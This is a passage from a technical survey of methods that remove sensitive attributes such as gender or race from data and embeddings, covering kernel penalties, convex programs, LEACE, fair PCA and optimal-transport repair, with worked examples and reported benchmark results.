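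Simai and colleagues tested the assumption on artificial data in which S depended on one of three hidden numbers, and they varied the strength of that dependence. A probe for S performed at chance at every strength. The two unrelated numbers could still be recovered almost perfectly, while the third became gradually harder to recover as its link with S grew stronger.

On Bias in Bios, the method kept more information about profession than Obliviator did at similar levels of gender leakage. Always guessing the majority gender would give 53.7% accuracy.

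| Source of embeddings | Gender accuracy, approximate | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% without task labels, 61% with them |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The results on DIAL were closer. For predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, the method only matched the version of Obliviator that uses task labels. These comparisons use the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run may do worse.

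Some dependence also remained, so the theorem's condition of independence did not hold exactly, even though the method outperformed its rival. A permutation test compares the measured HSIC with its values after shuffling S, and independent codes would fail it about one time in 20. On the task of predicting mentions, the cleaned codes failed none of 20 tests with 1,000 people each, but 13 of 20 with 5,000 each.

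Simai and colleagues also report faster training, at about 549 seconds on BERT embeddings compared with an estimated 1,506 seconds for 15 rounds of Obliviator on the same hardware. But Akbari and colleagues completed the removal in 483 seconds with a different setup, so the speed advantage may depend on the implementation.

The decoder can also change the attribute. Given a man's code and the value "woman" for S, it produces an embedding that a gender classifier almost always labels as a woman's. This checks that the decoder takes gender from S.

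### Whether HSIC measures what is kept

Both teams accept HSIC as a removal penalty, but they disagree about maximising it to preserve information. Akbari and colleagues argue that the functions used to detect S can also detect useful information, so a code whose HSIC with Y or X is high keeps that information accessible.

Simai and colleagues object that a higher HSIC need not mean more information. Multiplying every code by a constant leaves the mutual information between X and Z unchanged, since a recipient can divide by the same constant. But with a fixed Gaussian kernel, HSIC falls towards zero as the codes shrink. Two codes that carry different amounts of information can therefore be rescaled to have the same HSIC. Obliviator reduces this problem by normalising its codes, but Simai and colleagues say this does not make the two measures equivalent.

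HSIC can rank codes wrongly even without rescaling. Suppose there are 50 equally likely records. Code A splits them into two halves, while code B gives 14 records a unique value each and merges the other 36 into one value. With identity kernels, HSIC is higher for A (0.0100) than for B (0.0095), even though A keeps 1 bit of information about the record and B keeps 1.92. This happens because HSIC gives more weight to an even split than to many distinctions among small groups.

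The objection is therefore correct for preserving X as a whole. It matters less when the task is known, since extra bits about X may be useless for predicting Y. Reconstruction error has a similar weakness when it is above zero, because squared error depends on the scale of the features. An encoder may keep a large but irrelevant feature and discard a small but important one. To guarantee that a code with low error approximately preserves U, Simai and colleagues must also assume that small changes in X never correspond to large changes in U.

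The method with reconstruction did better in their experiments, but this doesn't show that reconstruction was the cause, because the two methods also differ in their number of rounds, their eigenvalue step and the size of their codes.

### Cleaned embeddings without a new encoder for each task

All these methods fit an encoder to each dataset. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with FairTFM, a model that learns in advance how to reduce sensitive information. A tabular foundation model reads a table of labelled examples and predicts labels for new rows in a single pass, without changing its weights. With FairTFM, the user also marks a column of the examples as sensitive, and the model produces predictions and embeddings that contain less information about that column. The new rows do not need to include S.

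FairTFM is trained on artificial tables. For each table, the training procedure picks a random column to serve as S, and the model learns to predict Y while a second output learns to predict S. Gradient reversal, described in the previous section, trains the rest of the model to make the second prediction fail. FairTFM therefore uses an adversary, but it shares one across all the tables instead of training a new one for each. A kernel penalty would also avoid that retraining, because it has no weights to learn.

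Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM on 120 tasks from American census surveys and 12 from other sources. On the census tasks, it reduced three measures of unfairness by 32% to 75% compared with the strongest ordinary tabular foundation model, but its accuracy was 2% to 11% lower.

They also tested the embeddings on income data from Alabama, using gender, race and age in turn as S and averaging the results. A probe's AUROC for S was 0.783 with the raw data and 0.542, close to chance, with the most strongly cleaned embeddings. With a much weaker setting, the AUROC for income fell only from 0.834 to 0.805. These figures come from different settings, so they don't show that a single embedding both hid S and predicted income this well.

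Their definition of a fair representation requires conditional independence, but the adversary does not see the new rows' task labels, so training pushes towards marginal independence. A user who needs equalised odds should check error rates on the task, especially when the sensitive attribute is age. In the Alabama test, classical models trained with fairness constraints achieved better trade-offs on error rates for age.

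### When a penalty works better than an adversary

A penalty works best with large batches because it uses only the current batch, whereas an adversary's weights retain what it learned from earlier ones. Simai and colleagues use batches of 16,384 people, which would contain about 164 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. A batch of 100 would contain one on average. Large batches are practical for finished embeddings and small encoders, but with an encoder for high-resolution images, memory may limit a batch to a few dozen examples.

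Exact HSIC also requires a lot of computation on large batches, since a batch of 16,384 needs a similarity table with 268 million entries. Random features require much less. In Simai and colleagues' tests at matched batch sizes, using random features instead of exact HSIC changed the difference between task accuracy and leakage by at most 1.9 percentage points, and exact HSIC was eight times slower at the largest size. Akbari and colleagues got better results from random features on the full dataset than from exact HSIC on smaller batches.

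The kernel width matters too. A wide kernel can miss fine detail, as described earlier, while a narrow one can count chance patterns as dependence and so cause the encoder to remove useful information. Both teams base the width on the median distance between codes, and Simai and colleagues recalculate it for every batch. They also rescale each code to the same length so that the encoder cannot lower the penalty by shrinking the codes. Akbari and colleagues found similar results over a broad range of widths. Like the kernel width, an adversary's architecture limits the dependence that can be detected.

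HSIC needs only one calculation however many groups there are, while MMD needs a comparison for each group. Both estimates become noisy when a batch contains few members of some groups. Hiding age and gender individually can leave a group such as older men identifiable, so combinations of attributes need separate attention. In a test on tweets, the F1 score for predicting these combinations was 9.1 points above the majority baseline with an adversarial method and 0 to 0.7 points above it with FaRM, depending on how FaRM combined the attributes.

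The clearest advantage of a penalty is stability, because the encoder has a fixed objective instead of an adversary that changes after every step. But the loss is still non-convex, and the single-encoder version of Obliviator oscillated even without an adversary. An adversary is still useful when batches must be small, or when S depends on sharp details of the representation that a smooth kernel would miss.

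## Convex programs and closed-form projections

A neural encoder trained with a fixed penalty can reach a different solution on every run, because its loss has many local minima. A convex program avoids this problem because every local minimum is also a global minimum. A closed form computes the best encoder directly from averages and covariances. Both methods limit the choice of encoders. Convex programs suit data with few possible values, and most closed forms equalise only some statistics of the groups.

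### Why convexity removes the luck

A set of encoders is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. A loss is convex if the loss of a weighted average of two encoders is never higher than the same weighted average of their losses. When both are convex, every local minimum has the lowest loss in the set, because if a better encoder existed, mixing in even a tiny share of it would lower the loss. A solver that reaches a minimum therefore gets the same loss wherever it starts.

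For discrete data, the encoder is a table of the chances P(z|x) of turning each x into each z, and blending two encoders means averaging their tables. Flávio du Pin Calmon and Nadia Fawaz used this in *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (2012), which minimises leakage under a distortion limit:

$$\min_{P(z\mid x)} I(S;Z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{x,z}P(x)\,P(z\mid x)\,d(x,z)\le D.$$

Here d(x,z) is the penalty for publishing z in place of x. The limit applies to a weighted sum of table entries, so a blend of two permitted encoders is also permitted. Leakage is convex. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two encoders handles each person. If the release includes the result of the toss, it leaks the average of what the two encoders leak. Withholding the result gives the blended encoder, which cannot leak more than that average because withholding information never increases leakage.

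In the three-score example, let the distortion be 1 for a changed score and 0 otherwise. If the encoder is allowed to change 15% of scores, then under the best table it publishes about 30% of the 3s as 1s and about 15% of the 1s as 3s. This reduces leakage from 0.18 bits to 0.05. If it is allowed to change 30%, it can publish every 3 as a 1 and leak nothing.

The privacy funnel replaces the distortion limit with I(X;Z) ≥ R, which makes the set of allowed encoders nonconvex. Suppose one encoder publishes 2 for a score of 2 and 1 for all other scores, while another publishes 1 for a score of 2 and 2 for all others. Both preserve 0.88 bits about the score, so both are allowed when R = 0.8. Their equal average publishes 1 or 2 with equal probability for every score, so its output contains no information about the score. Publishing a label for which encoder was used would preserve the information,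 but this requires extra codes, so the result is not an average of the two encoders' probability tables.

A distortion limit avoids this problem because it gives every code a fixed meaning. The second encoder changes every score, so a limit of 30% excludes it. But somebody must decide how much each kind of change counts toward the limit, and the number of changed scores may be a poor guide to what a recipient needs.

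### The same design for fair data

Calmon later led a team that built a fairness version, *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017). Their program rewrites a training set, including its labels. Its unknown is the table of chances of turning each record (s, x, y) into an altered record (x̂, ŷ):

$$\min\;\Delta\big(P_{\hat X,\hat Y},P_{X,Y}\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \left|\frac{P(\hat Y=y\mid S=s)}{P_{\text{target}}(y)}-1\right|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \mathbb E\big[\delta\big((x,y),(\hat X,\hat Y)\big)\mid s,x,y\big]\le c_{s,x,y}.$$

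The objective Δ, for example total variation, keeps the altered data as a whole close to the original. The discrimination constraint brings every group's label rates close to a common target. The distortion constraint applies to each kind of record separately, so the program cannot meet an average limit by changing a few people's records drastically. All the probabilities are weighted sums of table entries, so the problem is convex when Δ is convex.

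In the running example, the base rates are 0.1 and 0.5. With a target of 0.3 and ε = 0.1, both rates must end up between 0.27 and 0.33, so the program has to change the labels of at least 17% of each group.

The team tested the method on COMPAS, with race as S, and on the Adult dataset of American census records, with sex as S. They used a handful of features, sorted into coarse categories. Classifiers trained on the altered data discriminated much less and were slightly less accurate. But the discrimination constraint covers only the altered label, so the altered features can still reveal S and the method does not provide privacy.

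The coarse categories were necessary because the tables grow quickly. Twenty yes-or-no features allow about a million records, so a table mapping records to records has about a trillion entries. Each additional feature quadruples that number. The designer must also know how common every record is, and cannot learn this from a realistic sample. Salamatian and colleagues shrank the privacy version by first grouping similar records. This makes the program solvable, but the resulting encoder is no longer guaranteed to be the best one for the original data.

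### Fair PCA

An embedding from a language or vision model has hundreds of continuous features, so no table can describe its encoder. Projection methods restrict the encoder to linear functions instead. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the k directions along which the data vary most. Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, add one step for two groups:

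1. Find the direction from one group's average to the other's.
2. Keep only the directions at right angles to it.
3. Run ordinary PCA on what remains.

The problem is not convex, but its best solution can be computed directly from eigenvectors. In that solution, the two groups have the same average code, so no linear function of Z correlates with S. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix, matching the averages also makes Z independent of S, because only the averages could differ. Without such an assumption, a linear projection that hides S completely may not exist.

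On artificial data with 800 features, the method took less than half a second, while an earlier MMD-based version of fair PCA took about 43 seconds. Kleindessner and colleagues also give a variant that roughly matches the groups' covariances and a kernel version that runs the same steps on nonlinear features. The table shows parity gaps on the census data for three kinds of classifier, each trained on ten features.

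| Representation | Gap, linear classifier | Gap, kernel classifier | Gap, neural network | Accuracy, kernel classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 93.6% |
| Fair PCA | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 93.4% |
| Fair PCA, stronger covariance matching | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 86.9% |
| Fair kernel PCA | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 79.9% |

Fair PCA removed most of the linear classifier's gap but none of the kernel classifier's. The linear classifier with a gap of 0.00 was right 75.1% of the time, the same as answering "low income" for everyone, so that gap is less impressive than it looks. Kernel PCA narrowed all three gaps, but its kernel classifier was only about five percentage points more accurate than that constant answer.

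### LEACE and the guarantee against linear probes

Fair PCA reduces the number of features. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, instead look for the smallest change to an embedding that prevents every linear probe from predicting the sensitive attribute better than a constant guess. They prove that this condition holds exactly when every group has the same average embedding.

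One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. For any linear probe and any convex loss, such as log-loss, replacing each person's score with their group's average score cannot raise the expected loss. If the groups have the same average embedding, they also have the same average score, so the replacement gives everyone the same score. A constant guess therefore does at least as well as the probe.

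Many linear maps equalise the averages. The LEACE formula gives the one with the smallest mean squared change:

$$Z=X-W^{+}P\,W\,(X-\mathbb E X).$$

W whitens the data, which means that it rescales and rotates them until all directions have variance 1 and no two correlate. P picks out the part of the whitened data that correlates with S, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. With two groups, this removes a single direction. If δ is the difference between the groups' averages and Σ the covariance matrix of X, then

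$$Z=X-\delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{+}(X-\mathbb E X)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{+}\delta}.$$

The solution also minimises the change under every other squared distance defined by an inner product, so the designer doesn't have to choose one. Computing the averages and covariances takes only one pass through the data.

### An example where linear erasure is enough

One-hot encoding represents the three scores as (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The group averages are then (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and their difference δ is (−0.4, 0, 0.4). A linear map that removes δ must send scores 1 and 3 to the same point. LEACE sends both to (4/7, 0, 3/7) and leaves a score of 2 unchanged.

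The result depends only on whether the score is 2, which is independent of S, so even nonlinear probes cannot recover S from it. The mean squared change is 0.343. Removing δ by orthogonal projection would instead send scores 1 and 3 to (1/2, 0, 1/2), with a mean squared change of 0.35.

This success depends on how the score is encoded and on the small number of scores. If the score enters as a single number, there is only one direction to remove, and LEACE gives everyone the same code. With four one-hot scores, LEACE can fail to hide anything. For example, if the scores have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one group and the reverse in the other, removing δ equalises the group averages but leaves four distinct codes. A recipient who learns which code belongs to which score can then recover the original data.

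### An example where it fails

In the earlier example, one group always scores 2 and the other scores 1 or 3 with equal chance. Subtracting 2 from every score gives a code that is 0 in the first group and −1 or +1 in the second. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, yet the absolute value of the code determines S exactly.

A linear score with a cut-off can exploit part of this leak. A lender who approves everyone with a code above 0.5 approves half of one group and nobody in the other, a parity gap of 0.5. If the groups are equal in size, the same rule predicts S correctly 75% of the time. The theorem does not rule this out because the error rate is not a convex loss. Belrose and colleagues also prove that every linear predictor on the cleaned data satisfies statistical parity, but they define parity by average scores, not by the share of people above a threshold.

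### What linear erasure achieves in practice

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT embeddings of the biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance. Accuracy on profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the root-mean-square gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier to the cleaned embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Recipients of the embeddings will normally fit their own classifiers, so 0.158 is the better estimate of the gap they would see.

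Making the smallest possible change protects other information. A separate test removed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, at every layer of several language models. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model normally needed 0.69 bits to predict each byte of text, and the figure was the same after random directions were removed. It needed 1.73 bits after LEACE, and 3.24 bits after an earlier method that also equalises the averages but ignores correlations between features.

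The guarantee is exact only for the sample used to compute the averages. For new people, the averages match approximately, and less closely if the sample was small or the population has changed.

### Erasing S within each task label

LEACE targets marginal independence. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that marginal and conditional independence conflict even when only averages must match. The earlier formula also holds for averages. If the groups' averages match within each task label, their overall averages differ by the base-rate gap times the difference between the two labels' averages. When base rates are unequal, the groups can therefore match both within labels and overall only if the two labels have the same average, and then a linear probe cannot predict Y.

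He and colleagues therefore adapt LEACE to remove the differences between group averages within each task label. In the one-hot example, the average vectors for people who will not repay are (2/3, 1/3, 0) in one group and (0.4, 0.6, 0) in the other. Removing that difference merges scores 1 and 2, so the code records only whether the score is 3. Ordinary LEACE and the adapted version thus produce the codes that earlier satisfied marginal and conditional independence, respectively. Fitting the adapted version requires the task label and the sensitive attribute, but applying it to a new person requires neither.

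In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, ordinary LEACE left information about S among images with the same task label, for all four vision models. The team then used chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and S was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment. There, the adapted version did not conceal S better than LEACE, but it recovered most of the linear accuracy lost with LEACE while keeping leakage within each diagnosis within a preset margin of LEACE's.

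### A formula for the whole trade-off

Sadeghi and colleagues extend closed forms to nonlinear encoders. Each feature of Z is a weighted sum of kernel similarities between a new person and the people in the training data. The features must be nearly uncorrelated and have a variance close to 1, and the encoder maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z,Y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z,S).$$

Dep adds up the squared covariances between each feature of Z and a full set of functions of S or Y. Because it doesn't transform Z, the best encoder for every λ can be found by solving an eigenvalue problem. The number of non-negative eigenvalues is also the best number of features, which users of other methods have to guess. The time needed for the exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of people, but a random-feature approximation is practical for large datasets.

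With this simplification, Dep(Z,S) can be zero even when Z still depends on S. It is zero when every feature has the same average at each value of S, as in the code with values −1, 0 and +1. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that a few features built from many similarities will be approximately normal, in which case zero covariance implies independence. This assumption is plausible for rich data but fails when X has few values.

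In the running example, raising λ, the weight on hiding S, from 0 to 0.5 makes the code reveal more about S. With one feature, identity kernels and λ = 0, the encoder records only whether the score is 3, which leaks 0.15 bits about S. At λ = 0.5, the best feature takes the values −0.52, −0.83 and 1.52 at the three scores. This feature is less correlated with S, as intended, but its three values are distinct, so a recipient can recover the exact score, and leakage rises to 0.18 bits.

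### Matching whole distributions with a projection

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) still uses a linear projection but aims to match the groups' entire distributions. Its method, LEOPARD, chooses the r directions to keep by minimising the Gaussian-kernel maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups' projected embeddings. An orthogonal projection maps everyone to the same code only if the data do not vary in the directions it keeps.

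This problem has no closed-form solution, so the method goes back to gradient descent, which does not guarantee the best solution. The final step rounds the trained matrix to an exact projection, and Saillenfest and Lemberger prove a bound on how far this rounding can move the result. The bound does not cover how much of S remains, which they test with probes. Training also had difficulty removing strong linear traces of S, so the better version applies a form of LEACE first.

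The results on Bias in Bios, with neural-network probes, were as follows. Always guessing the majority gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 150 directions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 50 directions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |

LEOPARD with 150 directions therefore did better than FaRM on both measures. However, FaRM did better on another measure of the same codes, the effort a probe needs to learn gender. On the DIAL tweets, FaRM did better overall, with lower race accuracy (53.7%, compared with 57.2% for LEOPARD with 15 directions) and higher sentiment accuracy (73.9%, compared with 70.2%). Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to LEOPARD's linear projection, which has to discard many directions when an embedding stores S nonlinearly.

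### KINDER and the limits of its theorems

*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) turns the embedding into random cosine features, which approximate a Gaussian kernel, and then applies a linear projection. The basic version averages the features in each group and removes the directions along which the averages differ. Stronger versions also remove directions along which covariances or higher moments differ. The projection can be part of a network during training, so the rest of the network can adapt to it.

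The paper presents this as independence of the representation itself, whatever classifier a recipient uses. Its theorems support less than that:

- **Matching the chosen statistics.** With exact averages and every differing direction removed, the projected statistics agree across groups. This follows almost directly from the construction.
- **Full independence from those statistics.** This holds if the chosen statistics determine the whole distribution of the cleaned features. The theorem assumes that they do and does not show it for the moments used in the experiments.
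- **Full independence under an affine model.** Here each group's embedding is a group-specific linear map, plus a shift, of hidden features that are independent of S. Removing every direction in which the maps or shifts differ hides S completely, but it may also remove everything else. If one group's features are simply 10% larger than the other's, the maps differ in every direction and nothing useful remains.

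The code with values −1, 0 and +1 shows the limit of the basic version. The cosine features place the three values at three separate points. Equalising the group averages moves the point for 0 to the midpoint of the other two, so distance from the midpoint still reveals S, as it did originally. Matching covariances as well collapses all three points into one, which hides S but leaves no information. A random encoder could do better by replacing each 0 with −1 or +1 at random.

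Mogharabin and colleagues measured how much dependence remained as they matched more statistics on a set of tweets, with dialect as S. The table gives HSIC relative to its value before removal, and the size of the change relative to that of the features.

| Statistics matched | Remaining HSIC | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0.975 | 0.155 |
| Averages and covariances | 0.687 | 0.362 |
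| Averages, covariances and third moments | 0.433 | 0.540 |

Matching only the averages barely reduced the dependence, and even the strongest version in this test left more than 40% of it. The theorems assume exact averages and no discarded directions, but in practice the method estimates the averages and keeps only the leading directions. The paper bounds the resulting error in the matched statistics, but not in statistics outside the chosen set.

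KINDER can still make predictions fairer without hiding S. On Bias in Bios, it raised accuracy in predicting profession from 80.9% to 81.9% and cut the largest gap in true positive rates between men and women from 47.3 to 41.5 points, while LEACE cut it to 45.2. KINDER also lowered the root-mean-square gap over all professions from 16.2 to 15.2 points, but LEACE lowered it further, to 14.5. Some of the accuracy gain may come from the cosine features, which let a simple classifier use nonlinear patterns.

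The results were weakest for small groups defined by a combination of attributes. When one of the two networks tested predicted the length of intensive-care stays, KINDER reduced the average error from 2.59 to 2.52 days, but the error for the worst-served combination of race, gender and age rose from 5.55 to 7.01 days. Averages taken over a small group are unreliable, and a projection built from them can remove the wrong directions.

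## Moving groups onto a common distribution with optimal transport

A projection hides S by discarding the directions in which the groups differ. Optimal transport instead moves each group's values until all the groups have the same distribution, changing the values as little as possible. The encoder must know each person's S to do this, but it can then keep useful information that an encoder working from X alone would have to discard.

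### Matching people by rank

Suppose that X is a single number. To turn one distribution into another with the smallest total squared distance, match values by rank, so that the lowest value goes to the lowest and the median to the median. If a < b and c < d, sending a to c and b to d gives a total squared distance that is 2(b − a)(d − c) smaller than sending a to d and b to c.

The groups also need a common target. The usual choice is the barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average squared transport cost to all the groups. Since transport matches ranks, we can find it one rank at a time. Let Q_s(u) be the value at rank u in group s, for instance the median when u = 0.5. The number with the smallest average squared distance to the groups' values at that rank is their weighted average, so

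$$Q_B(u)=\sum_s P(S=s)\,Q_s(u),\qquad Z=Q_B\big(F_s(X)\big),$$

where F_s(X) is the person's rank within group s. Every group then has the distribution Q_B, and Z is independent of S.

In the three-score example, the groups are equal in size, so the new value is the midpoint of the two scores at each rank.

| Rank within the group | Score if S=0 | Score if S=1 | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
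| Next 30% | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Next 10% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Next 30% | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Top 10% | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean squared move is 0.25 in each group, and no other common distribution gives a lower average. Many people share a score, so the encoder has to break ties at random. A person with S=0 and a score of 1 gets a new value of 1, 1.5 or 2 with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

A lender who approves everyone with a new value of at least 2 approves half of each group. As with the three-code encoder described earlier, the groups' error rates then add up to 0.4, the minimum that the base-rate gap allows.

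The new values also keep 0.48 bits about repayment, the most that any leak-free code can keep, although the encoder was built without Y. This works because repayment rises with the score. If instead everyone with a score of 2 repaid and no one else did, the code that records whether the score is 2 would predict repayment perfectly. The transported values would be useless for a yes-or-no prediction, since 1.5 and 2.5 would each mix people who repay with people who do not. Transport preserves the order within each group, which helps only if that order matters for the task.

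### Repairing a table of data

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues introduced rank matching as a way to repair data. In their invented example, women's exam scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625, the average of their two scores. For more than two groups, they replace the average with the median of the groups' values at each rank, which minimises the total distance to those values rather than the total squared distance.

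The repair was meant to satisfy the 80% rule, an American guideline under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. On the American census records, full repair for gender reduced the balanced accuracy of predicting income from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit records, full repair for age reduced balanced accuracy from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Feldman and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from the data, because other fairness methods also lost accuracy on the German records. Repairing the census data for race and gender together reduced accuracy by about as much as the larger of the two reductions from repairing for each separately.

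At a given level of fairness, their repaired data gave higher accuracy than several earlier methods, including the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues. But their classifiers were already fairer and more accurate before any repair, possibly because they weighted the two outcomes equally, so only part of this advantage came from the repair.

The method handles only ordered attributes and repairs them one at a time, which can leave S predictable from their combinations. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and they are equal for every man and opposite for every woman. Each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing, but their product is +1 for every man and −1 for every woman.

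del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, therefore move whole records. There is no single ranking in several dimensions, so they solve a linear program that decides how much of each man's record to match with each woman's. When the groups differ in size, one record usually has several partners. One option is to move it to the average of its destinations. The other is to split it into several weighted copies, one for each destination.

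Averaging can expose S. In the three-score example, people with S=0 and a score of 1 would all move to about 1.42, a value that nobody with S=1 has. The best guess of S would then be right 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the raw scores. Splitting avoids this, but a decision about one person then requires drawing one of that person's copies at random.

They tested these repairs on five numerical features of the census data. The ratio below is women's rate of positive predictions divided by men's.

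| Repair | Error, logistic regression | Ratio, logistic regression | Error, random forest | Ratio, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.206 | 0.50 | 0.168 | 0.48 |
| One feature at a time | 0.213 | 0.94 | 0.215 | 1.09 |
| Whole records, averaged | 0.218 | 0.94 | 0.227 | 1.10 |
| Whole records, split | 0.208 | 1.00 | 0.205 | 1.00 |

Splitting did best on both measures. It barely reduced the logistic regression's accuracy, but the random forest lost about half of its advantage over predicting "low income" for everyone, which is wrong about 24% of the time in the full data. Some ratios were exactly 1 because the team repaired the test set itself, which made the men's and women's repaired records the same points. We therefore can't tell from this result how well the repair works for people who arrive later.

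The paper also gives a reason for choosing the barycentre. It bounds the increase in the best classifier's error, compared with a classifier that has both X and S, by

$$2\sqrt2\,K\Big(\sum_s P(S=s)\,W_2^2(P_s,\nu)\Big)^{1/2},$$

where ν is the common distribution, W₂² is the least average squared move, and K is the steepest slope of the chance that Y=1 as X changes. The barycentre minimises this expression. The bound can be very loose, however. In the three-score example it is about 1.41, while the actual increase is 0.2.

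As stated, the bound can also fail. Suppose the groups have identical scores, but everyone in one group repays and nobody in the other does. The repair moves nothing and both slopes are zero, so the bound is zero. Yet a recipient who cannot see S is wrong half the time. The proof applies each group's own best rule to the repaired data, which requires knowing S unless X predicts Y in the same way in both groups.

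### Two kinds of partial repair

An owner who wants to keep more accuracy can use what Feldman and colleagues call geometric repair, which moves each value only a fraction λ of the distance to its destination. This reduces the Wasserstein distance between the groups but may not make S harder to guess. del Barrio and colleagues give an example in which one group is spread evenly between 2 and 3 and the other between −3 and −2. The groups do not overlap until λ exceeds 0.8, so S remains perfectly predictable up to that point.

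In the three-score example, geometric repair makes S easier to guess. At λ = 0.5, the groups share only the values 1 and 3, and the best guess of S is right 85% of the time.

Their alternative, random repair, gives each person the fully repaired value with probability λ and the original value otherwise. Because the repaired values have the same distribution in both groups, they cancel in the comparison, and the total variation between the groups falls to exactly 1 − λ times its original value. In the example, setting λ = 0.5 lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2, which reduces the accuracy of the best guess to 60%. A fixed classifier's error is λ times its error on the fully repaired data plus 1 − λ times its error on the original data.

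In the census test, the logistic regression reached a ratio of 0.8 at λ = 0.3 with random repair (error 0.207) and at λ = 0.55 with geometric repair (error 0.214). The random forest reached it at λ = 0.5 with both methods, but its error was lower with random repair (0.193 compared with 0.208). At higher values of λ, however, geometric repair gave the forest better ratios.

### Moving predictions instead of data

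If there is only one task, transport can be applied to the finished prediction, which is a single number even when X has thousands of features. The method trains the best ordinary predictor with access to S, then moves each group's predictions to the barycentre of the groups' prediction distributions. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, proved that this gives the lowest squared error of any predictor that satisfies demographic parity.

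Suppose that 30% of candidates belong to group 1 and the rest to group 2. A candidate in group 1 has a predicted market salary of 40,000, and the candidate with the same rank in group 2 has a predicted salary of 50,000. Both then receive 0.3 × 40,000 + 0.7 × 50,000 = 47,000. The employer pays this pair 4,000 more in total than their predicted salaries, because the larger group's salaries have more weight in the average.

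Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, found the same predictor independently and gave the exact cost of parity. The lowest possible mean squared error rises by

$$\sum_s P(S=s)\,W_2^2(\mu_s,\bar\nu),$$

where μ_s is the distribution of the best ordinary predictions in group s and ν̄ is their barycentre. In the three-score example, the ordinary prediction is 1 for a score of 3 and 0 for everyone else. The barycentre gives 10% of each group a prediction of 1, 40% a prediction of 0.5 and the rest 0, so the cost is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

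Chzhen and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random number to every prediction, which lets them guarantee near-parity for any base predictor and any distribution of the data. The expected gap between two groups, at the worst threshold, is at most 6/√(N+1), where N is the number of people in the smaller group's calibration sample. Guaranteeing an expected gap of at most 0.06 therefore takes about 10,000 people in that sample. Calibration requires knowing each person's S but not their Y.

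The method was compared with other fair predictors on five datasets. The table gives the results for random forests, first for the ordinary forest, then for the strongest rival, then for the transport method. The gap is again the parity gap at the worst threshold.

| Prediction task (S) | Mean squared error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Crime in American communities (race) | 0.020 / 0.029 / 0.033 | 0.45 / 0.13 / 0.08 |
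| Law school grades (race) | 0.046 / 0.050 / 0.064 | 0.11 / 0.04 / 0.02 |
| Grades in a youth survey (race) | 0.055 / 0.065 / 0.070 | 0.55 / 0.07 / 0.03 |
| Portuguese pupils' grades (gender) | 3.59 / 3.87 / 4.18 | 0.45 / 0.07 / 0.02 |
| University grades (gender) | 1.31 / 1.40 / 1.49 | 0.10 / 0.02 / 0.01 |

On every task, transport had the smallest gap but a larger error than the rival method. Because the gaps differ, the table does not show which method would be more accurate at an equal gap.

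### From predictions back to representations

Predictions have to be transported again for every new model, and S must accompany each person's data until the last step. In *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, Xu and Strohmer (2022) point out that keeping S with the data exposes it to leaks. Transporting predictions also fails when a second organisation combines the first one's fair predictions with other data about the same people, because the second organisation needs S again to repair its own output.

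Xu and Strohmer therefore transport X itself before anyone trains a model. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the barycentre keeps at least as much information as any other version of X that is independent of S. In the three-score example, someone with both Z and S can recover every score, so Z keeps all 1.39 bits that the score carries beyond S. The best leak-free code built from the score alone keeps 0.88 bits. A recipient without S learns only 0.87 bits about the raw score from Z, but those bits are far more informative about repayment. Xu and Strohmer also transform the training labels, so that a model with access to S can learn less from the link between S and Y.

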